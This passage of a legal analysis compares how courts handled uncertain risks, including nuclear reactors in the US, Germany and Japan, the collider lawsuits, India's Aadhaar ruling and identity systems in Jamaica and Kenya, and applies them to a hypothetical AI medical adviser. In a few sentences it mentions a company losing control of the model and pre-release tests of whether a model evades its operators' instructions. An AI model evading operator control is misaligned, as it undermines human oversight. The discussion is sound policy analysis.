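Courts instead became more deferential. The waste dispute returned to the Supreme Court as *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing, told its boards to assume that permanently buried waste would never leak. It conceded that this was uncertain, and had called the evidence that the country could find a suitable burial site only "tentative but favorable". The appeals court held that the Commission could not keep such uncertainty from affecting the decision on each plant.

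The U.S. Supreme Court reversed without dissent. The Commission had disclosed the main uncertainties, and its assumption was one entry in a table that deliberately overstated other releases of radiation. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that the agency was making predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential". The Court left it to Congress, the agencies, state legislatures and ultimately the people to decide whether the country should rely on nuclear power.

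Lawyers for agencies still quote the phrase about the frontiers of science, but it mattered less to the outcome of that case than it may seem, because by the Court's own account no party seriously challenged the prediction that the waste would stay isolated. The parties disagreed about whether licensing boards had to consider the chance that the prediction was wrong. The prediction also combined very different kinds of uncertainty. The Commission's staff could estimate that a meteor big enough to damage a burial site would hit a given square kilometer once in 50 trillion years, but they had no comparable way to estimate whether politicians would ever agree on a site. The United States still has no permanent site for spent fuel from its power plants.

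*Environmental Decisionmaking*, a law review article that discusses the *Vermont Yankee* litigation, criticizes this kind of deference. It argues that standards of proof combine technical judgments with ethical choices, so specialists cannot decide the technical part separately and leave the rest to the law. Engineers can estimate how often an update to the medical adviser will fail, but deciding how sure they must be before millions of people receive the update requires a value judgment.

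Two other rulings from the spring of 1983 help show what guided the justices. In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy*, residents wanted regulators to consider their fear of an accident before the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted. The Court unanimously declined to require this, reasoning that NEPA covers changes to the physical environment and that a risk is not such a change. A day later, in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development Commission*, it upheld a California law that barred new reactors until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste. Federal law barred states from regulating nuclear safety, but California said its concern was the cost of plants with nowhere to send their waste, and the justices accepted this.

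In the same year, the Court let a federal agency discount a danger and let a state ban new reactors. Deference to legislatures and the agencies they authorized explains both rulings better than public opinion does, though a handful of cases can't rule out other explanations.

### *Loper Bright* and *Seven County*

Two recent decisions have changed this kind of deference in opposite directions. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abolished the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. The ruling did not end deference to agencies' findings of fact.

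*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A federal board had produced an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages, but the appeals court in Washington thought the study should have covered the extra drilling and refining that the railway would cause in more detail. All eight Supreme Court justices who took part disagreed. The majority told courts to give agencies substantial deference about what to study and in how much detail, and said that a flaw in a study need not undo the approval. *Calvert Cliffs* is still law, but a plaintiff who wants to delay a project by attacking its environmental study now has a much weaker case.

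The difference would matter in a challenge to the medical adviser. Suppose a statute lets an agency approve only "safe" medical products. A judge would have to decide whether "safe" covers the danger that the company loses control of the model behind the adviser. That is a question about the statute, so after *Loper Bright* the judge would answer it without deferring to the agency. If the judge decided that "safe" covers this danger, the agency would have to assess it. But if the agency then put the chance at one in 100,000, the judge would probably accept the figure.

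*Loper Bright* could also remove restraints. An agency that used an old law on medical devices to ban the adviser would have to persuade judges that the law allowed the ban, and the judges would not defer to the agency's own reading of it.

Constitutional rights may create another exception. In *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*, Adler (2021) accepts that courts probably defer most on scientific questions, but argues that they should not when an agency's action calls for strict constitutional review. If judges agreed, and treated the adviser's answers as protected speech, the agency would have to prove to them that the adviser was dangerous. Citizens who wanted the adviser withdrawn would still face a deferential court, because they have no comparable right.

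### Residual risk in Germany

German courts start from a constitutional right to life, which obliges the state to protect people from dangers that others create. In 1972 the authorities issued the first construction permit for a reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. The reactor was a fast breeder, which can turn uranium into plutonium fuel. A farmer who lived within a mile of the site sued, and the case reached the Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht.

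Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) that only the legislature could decide whether to use nuclear power, because the choice affected citizens' lives and freedom so deeply. Parliament had made that choice in the Atomic Energy Act. It did not have to pass another law for breeder reactors, although the constitution might oblige it to reconsider if new developments cast doubt on its original decision.

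The court then considered how safe a reactor had to be. The Act required every precaution necessary in the light of current science and technology, and the court read this to mean that the more serious the possible harm, the less likely it must be. But the Act did not demand absolute certainty. Some risk always remains beyond what experts can foresee, and the court held that citizens must live with this "residual risk," as German lawyers call it. A danger counts as residual risk when practical reason, applied to the best available knowledge, rules out its occurrence.

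The court set no numerical threshold. It left the executive to decide which risks were acceptable, reasoning that officials could adjust safety measures faster than parliament could.

Politicians eventually stopped the reactor. According to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the project, builders finished it in 1985, but the party governing the state of North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power and the plant never got permission to start. The project ended in March 1991.

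The court deferred to parliament again when parliament turned against nuclear power. After the disaster at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, parliament brought forward the closure of Germany's reactors, and their owners sued. In the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar* (2016), the court upheld most of the law. In its *Urteil BVG zum Verfassungsbeschwerdeverfahren* (2016), it objected to two effects on property. Two of the companies could no longer use substantial parts of the electricity allowances they had received in 2002, and the law gave owners no compensation for investments made in justified reliance on a 2010 extension of the reactors' operating lives. The government later agreed to pay the industry about €2.4 billion. The German parliament could probably ban the medical adviser even if experts disagreed about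 the danger, though it might have to compensate the company.

### Japan after Fukushima

Before 2011, Japanese opponents of nuclear power had won only two important rulings against reactors, and higher courts reversed both. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 caused three meltdowns at Fukushima, polls regularly showed majorities against restarting the country's reactors. Some judges then began to forbid it. Four of their orders took immediate effect:

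| Court | Reactors | Order | Lifted | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukui District Court | Takahama 3 and 4 | April 2015 | December 2015 | 8 months |
| Otsu District Court | Takahama 3 and 4 | March 2016 | March 2017 | 12 months |
| Hiroshima High Court | Ikata 3 | December 2017 | September 2018 | 9 months |
| Hiroshima High Court | Ikata 3 | January 2020 | March 2021 | 14 months |

The Otsu order was the first to shut down a running reactor. The first Hiroshima order concerned the chance of a huge eruption at Mount Aso, a volcano about 130 kilometers from the plant.

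A rule about evidence helped the plaintiffs. In a 1992 case about the Ikata plant, Japan's Supreme Court held that because the government has the safety records, it must first show that its safety review was reasonable. If it doesn't, judges may presume that the review was unreasonable. Lower courts have often put a similar burden on the power companies. So a judge who can't calculate the chance of an eruption can still ask whether the company has given a convincing reason to ignore the risk.

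The timing suggests that Fukushima made judges more willing to act, but the accident changed public opinion and the evidence at the same time, and it discredited the regulator to which judges had deferred. Most courts still refused to stop reactors. The first two rulings against restarts, at Oi in 2014 and Takahama in 2015, came from the same presiding judge in Fukui, and other judges overturned both. The Oi ruling had no immediate effect, and both reactors there were running again before the appeal ended.

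No order in the table lasted much more than a year, even though the country had just had a nuclear disaster and most people there opposed restarts. This is evidence against expecting a court to shut down a popular AI system before an accident. But a year can matter a great deal in AI if somebody uses it to test the next version.

### The collider lawsuits

CERN, the European physics laboratory, built the Large Hadron Collider to smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some theories allowed for these collisions to create microscopic black holes. Most physicists expected these to evaporate at once and pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years.

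Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, still feared the collider. In *Sancho v. U.S. Dept. of Energy* (2008), they asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to stop it from operating. They argued that the United States should have prepared an environmental study under NEPA because it had helped to pay for the machine. According to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA Save the World* (2009), the judge dismissed the case because the American contribution of $531 million was less than a tenth of the cost and US officials had no say in how the collider ran, so it was not a "major federal action".

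Wagner appealed and lost again in August 2010. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reprints the short ruling, which holds that a "speculative fear of future harm" does not give a plaintiff standing. The judges added that the US government did not control CERN and that an order against the government would not stop the collider, so the destruction of the Earth would not be attributable to the missing environmental study.

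A woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometers from the collider, wanted the German government to press CERN to limit the machine's energy until observations had disproved the danger. Germany's constitutional court declined to hear her complaint, but unlike the American judges, it explained what a successful complaint would need (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010).

The standard it set is surprisingly strict. The greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and scientists must be able to rule out an apocalyptic outcome for practical purposes. If experts are discussing an intelligible way for a catastrophe to happen, or can't completely exclude it, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state takes part in the dangerous activity, it must stop.

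The plaintiff failed because she had not made a coherent case that the danger existed. The court held that she could not do so by demanding that the government disprove a warning or by expressing a general distrust of physics. A plaintiff has to address the counterarguments and describe a causal chain that others can check independently. Otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by inventing a disaster to fit it. The judges distinguished the collider from Kalkar on this ground, because everyone in Kalkar agreed that a reactor holds deadly radioactivity and the only question was whether engineers could contain it.

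The court also limited judges to checking whether the government has gathered the available knowledge and made a responsible assessment. Judges do not decide scientific controversies themselves.

### An expected-loss calculation

None of these rulings examined the physics. Law professor Eric Johnson (2009) asked in *The Black Hole Case* what an American judge could do if a lawsuit got that far, and he found that the usual legal tools fail.

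Some US courts grant an injunction before trial if the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and would suffer far more hardship than the defendant. In a suit to stop a particle collider that the plaintiff fears could destroy the world, that harm would outweigh any hardship to physicists, so the injunction would depend on whether the questions are serious. A judge can't tell that from the equations. The rules on expert testimony don't help much, because they favor theories that scientists can test and generally accept. The only decisive test of the collider's safety would be to run it, and the scientists who accept that it is safe have an interest in running it.

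The remaining tool is to compare costs and benefits. Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, had tried this for an older accelerator on Long Island, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Critics feared that it would produce "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert the whole planet into similar matter. Over ten years, Posner put the machine's benefits at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion. He put the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after discounting for time. The net value is:

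benefits − costs − (chance of catastrophe × loss)

Posner assumed a yearly chance of one in 10 million, or one in a million over the ten years. One millionth of $500 trillion is $500 million, so the net result is $2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − $0.5 billion, a loss of $100 million, and the experiment is not worth running on these figures. The next table changes only the probability.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected loss over ten years | Net value |
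|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 million | $1,000 million | −$600 million |
| 1 in 10 million | $500 million | −$100 million |
| 1 in 15 million | $333 million | +$67 million |
| 1 in 100 million | $50 million | +$350 million |

The answer depends on whether the yearly chance of an accident is above or below one in 12.5 million, and no witness could tell a judge which it is. Even if people survived such accidents and could count them, it would take about 37 million years without one to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance was lower. A strangelet disaster would leave no survivors, so its chance can be estimated only from theory.

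The other inputs are hardly more reliable. Posner admitted that his figure for the yearly research benefit was arbitrary. He also valued a life at only $50,000, because people will pay very little to avoid tiny risks. Johnson replied that a death is equally bad however unlikely it was, and that economists usually valued a life at about $5 million. Applying that figure to the six billion people then alive moves the dividing line to a risk of about one in 750 million a year. But Johnson could also turn Posner's loss into a gain of $1.1 billion by raising the assumed benefit and lowering the value of a life only moderately.

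### Judging the experts

Johnson proposed that judges examine the people who made the safety assessment, since they can't examine the physics. He took part of the reasoning from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. When experts calculate the chance of a disaster, their figure holds only if their argument is sound. The full probability is:

(chance the argument is sound × chance of disaster if it is) + (chance it is flawed × chance of disaster if it is)

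Suppose, using invented numbers, that physicists put the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that their argument contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does, the risk from a flawed argument is one in a million. This is a thousand times the physicists' own figure, and enough to make Posner's experiment not worth running. When experts report a very small risk, the possibility that they have made a mistake can matter more than the risk they calculated.

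He suggested four lines of inquiry for a judge. The first is how settled the underlying theory is. In 1999 physicists argued that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. By 2001 some theories implied that the new collider could. The 2003 safety case relied on the claim that any black holes would evaporate, but a respected theorist questioned that claim the next year, and CERN stopped relying on it. A new safety argument appeared in 2008, shortly before the collider was due to start.

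The judge could then look for ordinary mistakes. The 2008 argument depended partly on observations of eight white dwarf stars, which dangerous black holes should already have destroyed if they could form. It cited a single paper for five of them. Competent scientists do make serious errors. In a 1954 test, American weapons designers expected five megatons and got fifteen because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave.

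The judge could also ask whether doubters felt free to speak, and whether the assessors had something to gain. Johnson reports that everyone who wrote the two major papers behind the collider's safety case had links to CERN. He thought it would cause a scandal if a drug company relied on a safety review like that. Courts are used to this sort of inquiry, since they can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath.

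Still, the method has a serious gap because it can't establish how likely the disaster is. It can show that an assessment deserves less trust, but a safety argument can be flawed even when the technology is safe. In the example above, somebody still has to estimate the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and that estimate is no easier to verify than the original one.

Johnson's approach could also justify stopping almost anything. People in every specialized field depend on it for their careers, and a field that openly corrects its mistakes will seem less reliable than one that hides them. Johnson recognized that "frivolous objectors" could use courts to halt any science too complicated for a layperson, and he took no position on whether a judge should stop the collider. His questions make more sense once an objector has presented a coherent causal chain, as the German court required.

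One of his examples suggests that a court may not be the best place to ask these questions. A safety report on the Long Island collider put the risk at up to one in 5,000 under one set of assumptions, and said this left a comfortable margin of error. After the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out flaws in the analysis, the team revised its figure to one in 50,000 and stopped judging what risk was acceptable. Kent got these changes without a lawsuit, but he understood the calculations, which few judges would.

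He relied on a coal case to explain what a judge should do once the danger seems real. In *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* (1946), a mine was removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above a railway. The trial judge refused an injunction because a landslide was unlikely to hit a train. The appeals court disagreed, writing that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that principle would forbid the railway as well as the mine. It was workable in 1946 because an injunction would protect lives and cost mostly money.

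In 2012, physicists used the collider to discover the Higgs boson, the particle they most wanted to find. The collider has now run safely for years, which is some evidence against the black-hole theory but doesn't show whether the assessors in 2008 had good reason to be confident.

### What carries over to AI

The nuclear power and collider cases are poor guides to how courts would treat the AI medical adviser, because withdrawing the adviser would lead to about 5,000 more deaths a year. Judges could see stopping the collider as a delay in gaining knowledge. If a nuclear plant stayed shut, people could get their electricity from coal. Coal had its own dangers, but nobody could easily identify the people who would die because one nuclear plant was closed.

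The difficulty with probabilities does carry over. If a catastrophe would kill five million people, the dividing line for the adviser is a yearly chance of one in a thousand. That is far higher than Posner's figure, but it would still take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to confirm from experience alone that the true chance was lower. Reactors have at least run for about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, with a few severe accidents from which engineers could learn. A new AI model has no such record, and even millions of consultations would not be independent tests, because all of its users depend on the same software.

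AI is easier to examine than a collider in one respect, because testers can run a model in isolation before its release and see whether it gives dangerous advice or evades its operators' instructions. Such tests can't establish a tiny probability of disaster, but they can document failures, which is evidence that Wagner and Sancho lacked. If plaintiffs could show that the last update had briefly given 40,000 patients the wrong dose, a judge could easily follow the causal chain. On the danger of wrong doses, they would be closer to the position of the farmer at Kalkar, who didn't have to prove that radioactivity kills.

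Loss of control is harder to classify. It has never caused a catastrophe, and experts disagree about how it would. But the disagreement is among people within the field. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. CERN's leaders never said anything similar about black holes. Under the German test, a catastrophe that experts seriously discuss can oblige the state to take precautions, though judges would let the government choose which ones. An American court could still call the danger speculative.

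A court would have less trouble finding a defendant in an AI case than in the collider case. CERN has legal immunity in its member states, and nobody had properly served it with the American lawsuit. The large US AI companies are ordinary corporations, so a judge can demand their documents and order their products off the market. Johnson's questions about bias would apply well to these companies, since they assess the safety of their own models and lose sales if they delay a release.

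The main thing US courts lack is a general law requiring AI models to be licensed. The judges in *Calvert Cliffs* could delay an industry because reactors needed a federal license and NEPA specified what the licensing agency had to study. If the medical adviser needs approval as a medical device, its opponents can ask a court to enforce the conditions of that approval. If the company releases the same model as a general chatbot, there may be no approval to challenge and no study that the law required.

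## India's biometric identity system

India's Supreme Court had to decide whether to strike down a biometric identity system that more than a billion people had joined and that many of them needed to collect food rations. Closing a single nuclear reactor, by contrast, rarely cut off anyone's electricity.

Indians call the system Aadhaar, Hindi for "foundation." In September 2018 the Supreme Court of India, in *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India*, upheld most of it by four votes to one but limited who could use it and for what.

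### How Aadhaar works

A government agency, the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), runs the system:

1. A resident gives a name, date of birth, gender and address. A machine records a photograph, ten fingerprints and scans of both irises.
2. The agency's central database compares the fingerprints and irises with those it already holds. If nothing matches, the person gets a 12-digit number. A second attempt by the same person should fail.
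3. To collect subsidized grain, the person gives the number at a ration shop and puts a finger on a scanner.
4. The shop's device sends both to the database, which answers yes or no.

The government argued that corruption was draining its welfare schemes, which cost about 3% of GDP, because officials couldn't tell who was entitled to benefits. Aadhaar also gave an identity document to many poor people who had never had one. *Questions of Fact* (2018), from the French research institute Ifri, reported that welfare researchers had largely refuted these arguments. A fingerprint check can stop someone from collecting a dead neighbor's grain, but it can't stop a shopkeeper from recording five kilos and handing over four.

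Still, Aadhaar is popular. The consultancy Dalberg surveyed about 167,000 people for *State of Aadhaar 2019*. 92% of holders were satisfied and 90% trusted the system's security, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics benefits push Aadhaar to 92 percent satisfaction rate*. About 80% thought Aadhaar had made rations, public work schemes and pensions more reliable. Omidyar Network India, an investment group, paid for the survey, and the Free Press Journal reported that it had no questions about worries over privacy and surveillance. Dalberg did the survey after the judgment, so it doesn't measure what Indians thought during the case.

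The most serious harm was hunger. Fingerprints wear away with age and manual work, and scanners and phone connections fail, so some people could not collect their rations. In another survey, which the Center for Global Development in Washington discusses, about 2% of people reported missing rations because of Aadhaar, a third of the 6.5% who missed them for other reasons, such as empty shops. If that share held for all the roughly 800 million Indians entitled to subsidized grain, about 17 million would miss rations. In 2017 Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in the state of Jharkhand, died after her family lost its ration card for not linking it to Aadhaar. Her family said she had starved, while officials blamed malaria.

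Critics also feared surveillance. If banks, phone companies, hospitals and tax offices all file their records under the same number, anyone with access to those records can combine them into a profile of a person. A person whose fingerprints leak also can't get new ones. In January 2018 a reporter for The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, paid 500 rupees (about $8) for a login that gave access to the names and addresses of Aadhaar holders. UIDAI replied that no biometric data had leaked.

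### Six years of litigation

In 2012, K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, asked the Supreme Court to scrap Aadhaar. The government had launched the scheme by executive order in 2009, and about 200 million people had already joined, although no statute governed it. Twenty-nine more petitions followed.

In September 2013 the court ordered that nobody should suffer for lacking an Aadhaar number. According to the legal researcher Usha Ramanathan (2015), the court refused two weeks later to change that order, and in March 2014 it told officials to rewrite any forms that required the number.

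Many officials carried on as before. The news site Scroll.in reported that they told applicants that their superiors had sent no new instructions, or that the computer would not accept a form without the number. Voters had little chance to notice this evasion.

In August 2015 the court tried again to restrain Aadhaar, limiting its use to food rations, kerosene and cooking gas and repeating that nobody had to enroll. In October it allowed Aadhaar's use in four more schemes. But the government had argued that Indians had no constitutional right to privacy, and the judges sent that question to a larger bench, which took two years to answer it.

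Political support for Aadhaar grew. Narendra Modi's party had called the system a waste of money while campaigning, according to Biometric Update, but kept and expanded it after winning power in 2014. In March 2016 parliament passed the Aadhaar Act. Section 7 let the government demand an Aadhaar number from anyone seeking a benefit paid for by the central budget. Ministers, who had no majority in the upper house, presented the act as a money bill, a type of tax and spending bill that the upper house cannot block.

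In 2017 officials also demanded the Aadhaar number for tax returns, bank accounts and mobile phones. The Quint reported that the court turned down a request for an urgent hearing. Senior lawyer A.S. Chandiok told BloombergQuint, in *Aadhaar* (2017), that a dispute between ministers and judges over judicial appointments might explain why the court did not enforce its orders. That would fit the theory that judges avoid fights they may lose, but it is one lawyer's guess. *The (Continuing) Doctrine of Judicial Evasion in the Aadhaar Case* (2017), a post on the constitutional law blog IndConLawPhil, blamed the court. It argued that by not deciding while the state kept enrolling people, the judges were in effect deciding for the state.

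In August 2017 nine judges unanimously recognized privacy as a constitutional right, in a 547-page decision that Tomlinson (2017), in *Case Law, India*, called a landmark. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), the ruling sent Aadhaar enrollment and linking "on overdrive", as officials tried to present the court with an accomplished fact. Five judges finally heard the Aadhaar case over 38 days in early 2018. By their count, almost 1.1 billion people had enrolled.

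### The proportionality test

Justice A.K. Sikri wrote for three of the five judges. Justice Ashok Bhushan agreed with most of the result in a separate opinion, and Justice D.Y. Chandrachud dissented.

Under the 2017 ruling, a limit on privacy must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and be proportionate. Courts in Canada, Germany and Britain also use some form of proportionality test. All five judges accepted that helping the poor was a legitimate aim. The table compares how Sikri and Chandrachud applied the four steps of the proportionality test to the use of Aadhaar for welfare.

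| Step | Sikri, for the majority | Chandrachud, dissenting |
|---|---|---|
| Is the aim proper? | Yes, benefits should reach the people entitled to them | Yes |
| Is the measure suited to it? | Yes, biometrics prevent duplicate identities | Biometric matching is a matter of probability, and its errors exclude eligible people |
| Would something less intrusive work as well? | No equally effective alternative exists | The state has not shown that less intrusive methods would fail |
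| Is it worth the cost to the right? | Yes, it takes little data and helps the poor live with dignity | No, it allows profiling and makes people's rights depend on an algorithm |

The result of the third step depends on who bears the burden of proof. Nobody had fairly tested Aadhaar against alternatives such as smart cards that store a fingerprint on the card instead of in a central database. Without that evidence, the challengers can't prove that such a card would work as well, nor can the government prove that it wouldn't, so whichever side bears the burden loses.

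At the fourth step, Sikri relied on UIDAI's claim that its biometric checks were 99.76% accurate. He reasoned that scrapping Aadhaar would make 99.76% of beneficiaries suffer for the sake of the rest. Even if that figure were right, the checks would fail for about 2.6 million of 1.1 billion people. His reasoning was also mistaken, because people who had collected grain with paper ration cards before Aadhaar could presumably have done so again. The judges needed to know how many people each system wrongly turned away and how much grain thieves stole under each.

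The judges were badly placed to find out because, as Ifri explains, India's Supreme Court hears such cases directly, without a trial, and relies on sworn written statements whose accuracy it can't properly check. The majority relied heavily on a PowerPoint presentation by UIDAI's chief executive for its findings on security. Chandrachud pointed to the government's own Economic Survey for 2016–17, which cited estimated authentication failure rates of 49% in Jharkhand and 6% in Gujarat. A failed scan doesn't always mean a lost ration, since the person can try again, but those rates are hard to reconcile with the 99.76% figure.

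The majority acknowledged that Aadhaar had failed some people. It recorded the attorney general's promise that nobody would lose a benefit because a scan failed, and said officials should accept other proof of identity in such cases. Sikri wrote that the remedy was to "plug the loopholes" and keep the project. These safeguards protect people only if local officials follow them, and they had disregarded the court's earlier orders.

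Suppose a health ministry required everyone who wanted subsidized medicine to consult the AI medical adviser first. Under the majority's approach, the ministry would probably win by citing the lives saved and promising a human doctor to anyone the adviser failed. Chandrachud's dissent would require the ministry to show that voluntary use would save far fewer lives.

### Limits on other uses

The judges were much stricter outside welfare. All five rejected the part of section 57 that let private companies demand Aadhaar checks under a contract, because a contract is not a law. They also all struck down an order, based on a ministry circular, to link mobile phone numbers to Aadhaar. All but Bhushan struck down the rule requiring people to link their bank accounts. The majority found it disproportionate to freeze the account of anyone who failed to provide an Aadhaar number.

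The majority cut the time UIDAI could keep records of identity checks from five years to six months. It also struck down a provision that let a fairly senior official disclose data for national security, and suggested that parliament require approval from a higher-ranking official and preferably also a judge. The court barred schools from making children enroll, but let the tax authorities keep requiring the number.

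Chandrachud would have declared the whole system unconstitutional, partly because he thought the government had misused the money-bill procedure to get around the upper house. He would have barred any use of the data for a year and had it destroyed if parliament passed no adequate law by then. His remedy was harsher than the Israeli ruling on phone tracking, which left the system running in the meantime. Under his order, hundreds of millions of people would have had to go back to older ways of collecting benefits while they waited for parliament.

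Chandrachud and the majority also disagreed about the interim orders. He wrote that the government should have asked the court to change them before expanding the system. The majority's ruling in practice let the government escape the orders by passing a law. It held that the 2016 act had changed the legal position, so later demands for the number did not violate the earlier orders.

### After the judgment

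The restrictions were weaker in practice than in law. In Dalberg's survey, people who had used Aadhaar to get a SIM card or a bank account said their provider would accept no other ID. According to the Center for Global Development, the survey also found that many people wrongly believed the law still required Aadhaar for a bank account or school enrollment.

In 2019 parliament amended the act, deleting section 57 but letting banks and phone companies use Aadhaar to identify customers who agreed to it. The companies thus regained much of the access they had lost, though a statute now authorized it and, in theory, customers had to consent.

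Supreme Court Observer's *Judgment in Plain English* explains that in January 2021 the court refused, by four votes to one, to review its judgment. Chandrachud dissented again. A later bench had cast doubt on the money-bill reasoning, but the majority held that a change in the law was not a ground for review.

The government opened the system further to private firms on January 31, 2025. Under the new rules, a firm can propose a use to a central or state ministry, which may forward it to UIDAI (The Hindu, *UIDAI notifies rules for private entities to perform Aadhaar authentication*, 2025). The government's Press Information Bureau (2025) named online shopping, travel, hospitality and health among the sectors that could benefit. The rules are narrower than the old section 57 because a firm needs approval and not just a contract, but they let companies back into an area from which all five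 judges had removed them. A critic writing in Moneylife reported that about 550 organizations were already using Aadhaar authentication in January 2025, and that a challenge to the amended law was still pending.

The judges themselves now treat Aadhaar as an ordinary document. In August 2025 the Supreme Court told election officials in the state of Bihar to accept it from people contesting their omission from the voter list.

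### Did enrollment settle the case?

The majority's opinion contains good evidence that it did. The judges refused to cancel enrollments from before the 2016 act because everyone would have had to enroll again. They also wrote that a project reaching "hundreds of millions of deserving persons" should not be struck down over unproven claims that it excluded some people. Both arguments would have been much weaker in 2012.

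But the number of users can't fully explain the judgment, because the court struck down the requirements to link phones and bank accounts to Aadhaar even though hundreds of millions of people had already linked theirs. The court probably treated welfare differently because people stood to lose more. Customers could keep their phones and bank accounts without the linking requirements, but if the court had ended Aadhaar's use for welfare, some people might have gone without food until officials restored the old system.

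The court might have upheld Aadhaar even if it had ruled in 2013, since Indian judges had long pressed governments to deliver food and pensions to the poor. Chandrachud voted to stop the system although it had as many users when he considered it as when the majority did. Enrollment made a complete ban much less likely, but the judges could still have ordered one.

The government built this advantage partly by disregarding the court. A satisfied user in 2019 might have joined only because a clerk had insisted on the number in 2014, against the court's order. An AI company could gain a similar advantage without breaking any order. If a lawsuit over the medical adviser took six years and nobody paused its use, clinics might hire fewer doctors and might be unable to do without the adviser by the time the court ruled.

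### Jamaica and Kenya

Seven months after the Indian judgment, three Jamaican judges struck down a national identity law. Parliament had passed it in November 2017 with 268 amendments and without the opposition present, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *NIDS Timeline* (2019). The law required every citizen and resident to register and made it a crime to refuse without a reasonable excuse. When the judges ruled, the law had not come into force and nobody had enrolled.

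In *Julian J Robinson v The Attorney General of Jamaica* (2019), both sides agreed that a national identity system would be beneficial. Robinson, an opposition politician, objected to how Jamaica's law set one up. The Supreme Court of Jamaica unanimously found parts of the law unconstitutional and struck down all of it because the rest could not stand without them. The judges studied both the majority opinion and Chandrachud's dissent in the Aadhaar case, and the Indian lawyer Gautam Bhatia described in *The Afterlife of the Aadhaar Dissent* how they adopted Chandrachud's reasoning. In 2021, Jamaica's parliament passed a replacement law that made enrollment voluntary.

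Kenya's government introduced a similar system, Huduma Namba, in December 2018 through an amendment to an existing law. Opponents sued within weeks. In April 2019 judges partly allowed the project to continue (Mutung'u and Satar, 2020), and the government then registered about 37 million people. In January 2020 the High Court halted the system until the country had an adequate legal framework for it (Cullen, 2020, *High Court of Kenya suspends implementation of biometric ID system*). The court also ruled out collecting DNA and GPS coordinates, which it found intrusive and unnecessary.

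The next day the Government of Kenya announced in *Government to Roll Out Huduma Namba Second Phase* (2020) that the judges had validated the system. The government issued new regulations and began handing out cards that November. In October 2021 the High Court ruled the rollout unlawful because officials had not first carried out the data protection impact assessment that a 2019 statute required. A new president replaced the scheme in 2023.

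| | India, 2018 | Jamaica, 2019 | Kenya, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People enrolled | Almost 1.1 billion | None | About 37 million |
| Did people already rely on it? | Yes, for food and other benefits | No | Hardly |
| Penalty for refusing | Loss of benefits | Criminal prosecution | Interim orders limited compulsion |
| Result | Mostly upheld | Entire law struck down | Halted until better rules existed |

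### Timing, popularity or legal text

Popularity explains little of this difference. The parties in Jamaica agreed that a national identity system had benefits, yet all three judges ruled against the law. There are no polls from Jamaica or Kenya comparable to Dalberg's, so public opinion may have mattered more than this suggests.

The legal texts matter more. Jamaica's constitution allows only limits on rights that are "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society", so the government must justify them. Chief Justice Bryan Sykes wrote that the old presumption in favor of a statute no longer worked as it once had. The Indian majority chose a looser standard, asking whether the law was just, fair and reasonable. But Chandrachud reached nearly the Jamaican result under India's constitution, so its text did not require the majority's decision. The Jamaican law was also harsher because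 it threatened to prosecute people who did not enroll, which India never did.

Timing fits all three cases best when it is measured by how much people depended on the system rather than how many had enrolled. Kenya had registered most of its adults, but few of them needed the new number for anything yet, so judges could halt the system with little disruption to the public. Three cases are too few to establish that timing explains the rulings, though. Another possible explanation is that the Jamaican and Kenyan courts were not their countries' highest courts, and judges may find it easier to stop a national project when a higher court can correct them.

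How early someone can sue depends partly on legal text. Jamaica's attorney general argued that Robinson had sued too early, but the constitution let him sue over a right that was "likely to be contravened". A US plaintiff who challenged the medical adviser before its launch would have to show a much more definite injury. By the time anyone could show one, patients might already depend on the adviser.

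## Police facial recognition and location searches

India's Aadhaar system checks people who present themselves at a counter, while British police use similar technology, called live facial recognition, to pick wanted people out of a crowd. The police technology relies on AI, has majority support in polls, leads to hundreds of arrests a year and sometimes matches the wrong person. The lawsuits against it are the closest courts have come to a case like the medical adviser's, though nobody expects these cameras to cause a catastrophe. Judges ruled against one police force in 2020 and in favor of another in 2026.

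### From watchlist to arrest

The Court of Appeal, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), described how the system works:

1. Police compile a watchlist of photographs, mostly taken in custody. Software turns each face into a set of numbers, called a biometric template.
2. A camera films people as they walk past, and the software makes a template of each face.
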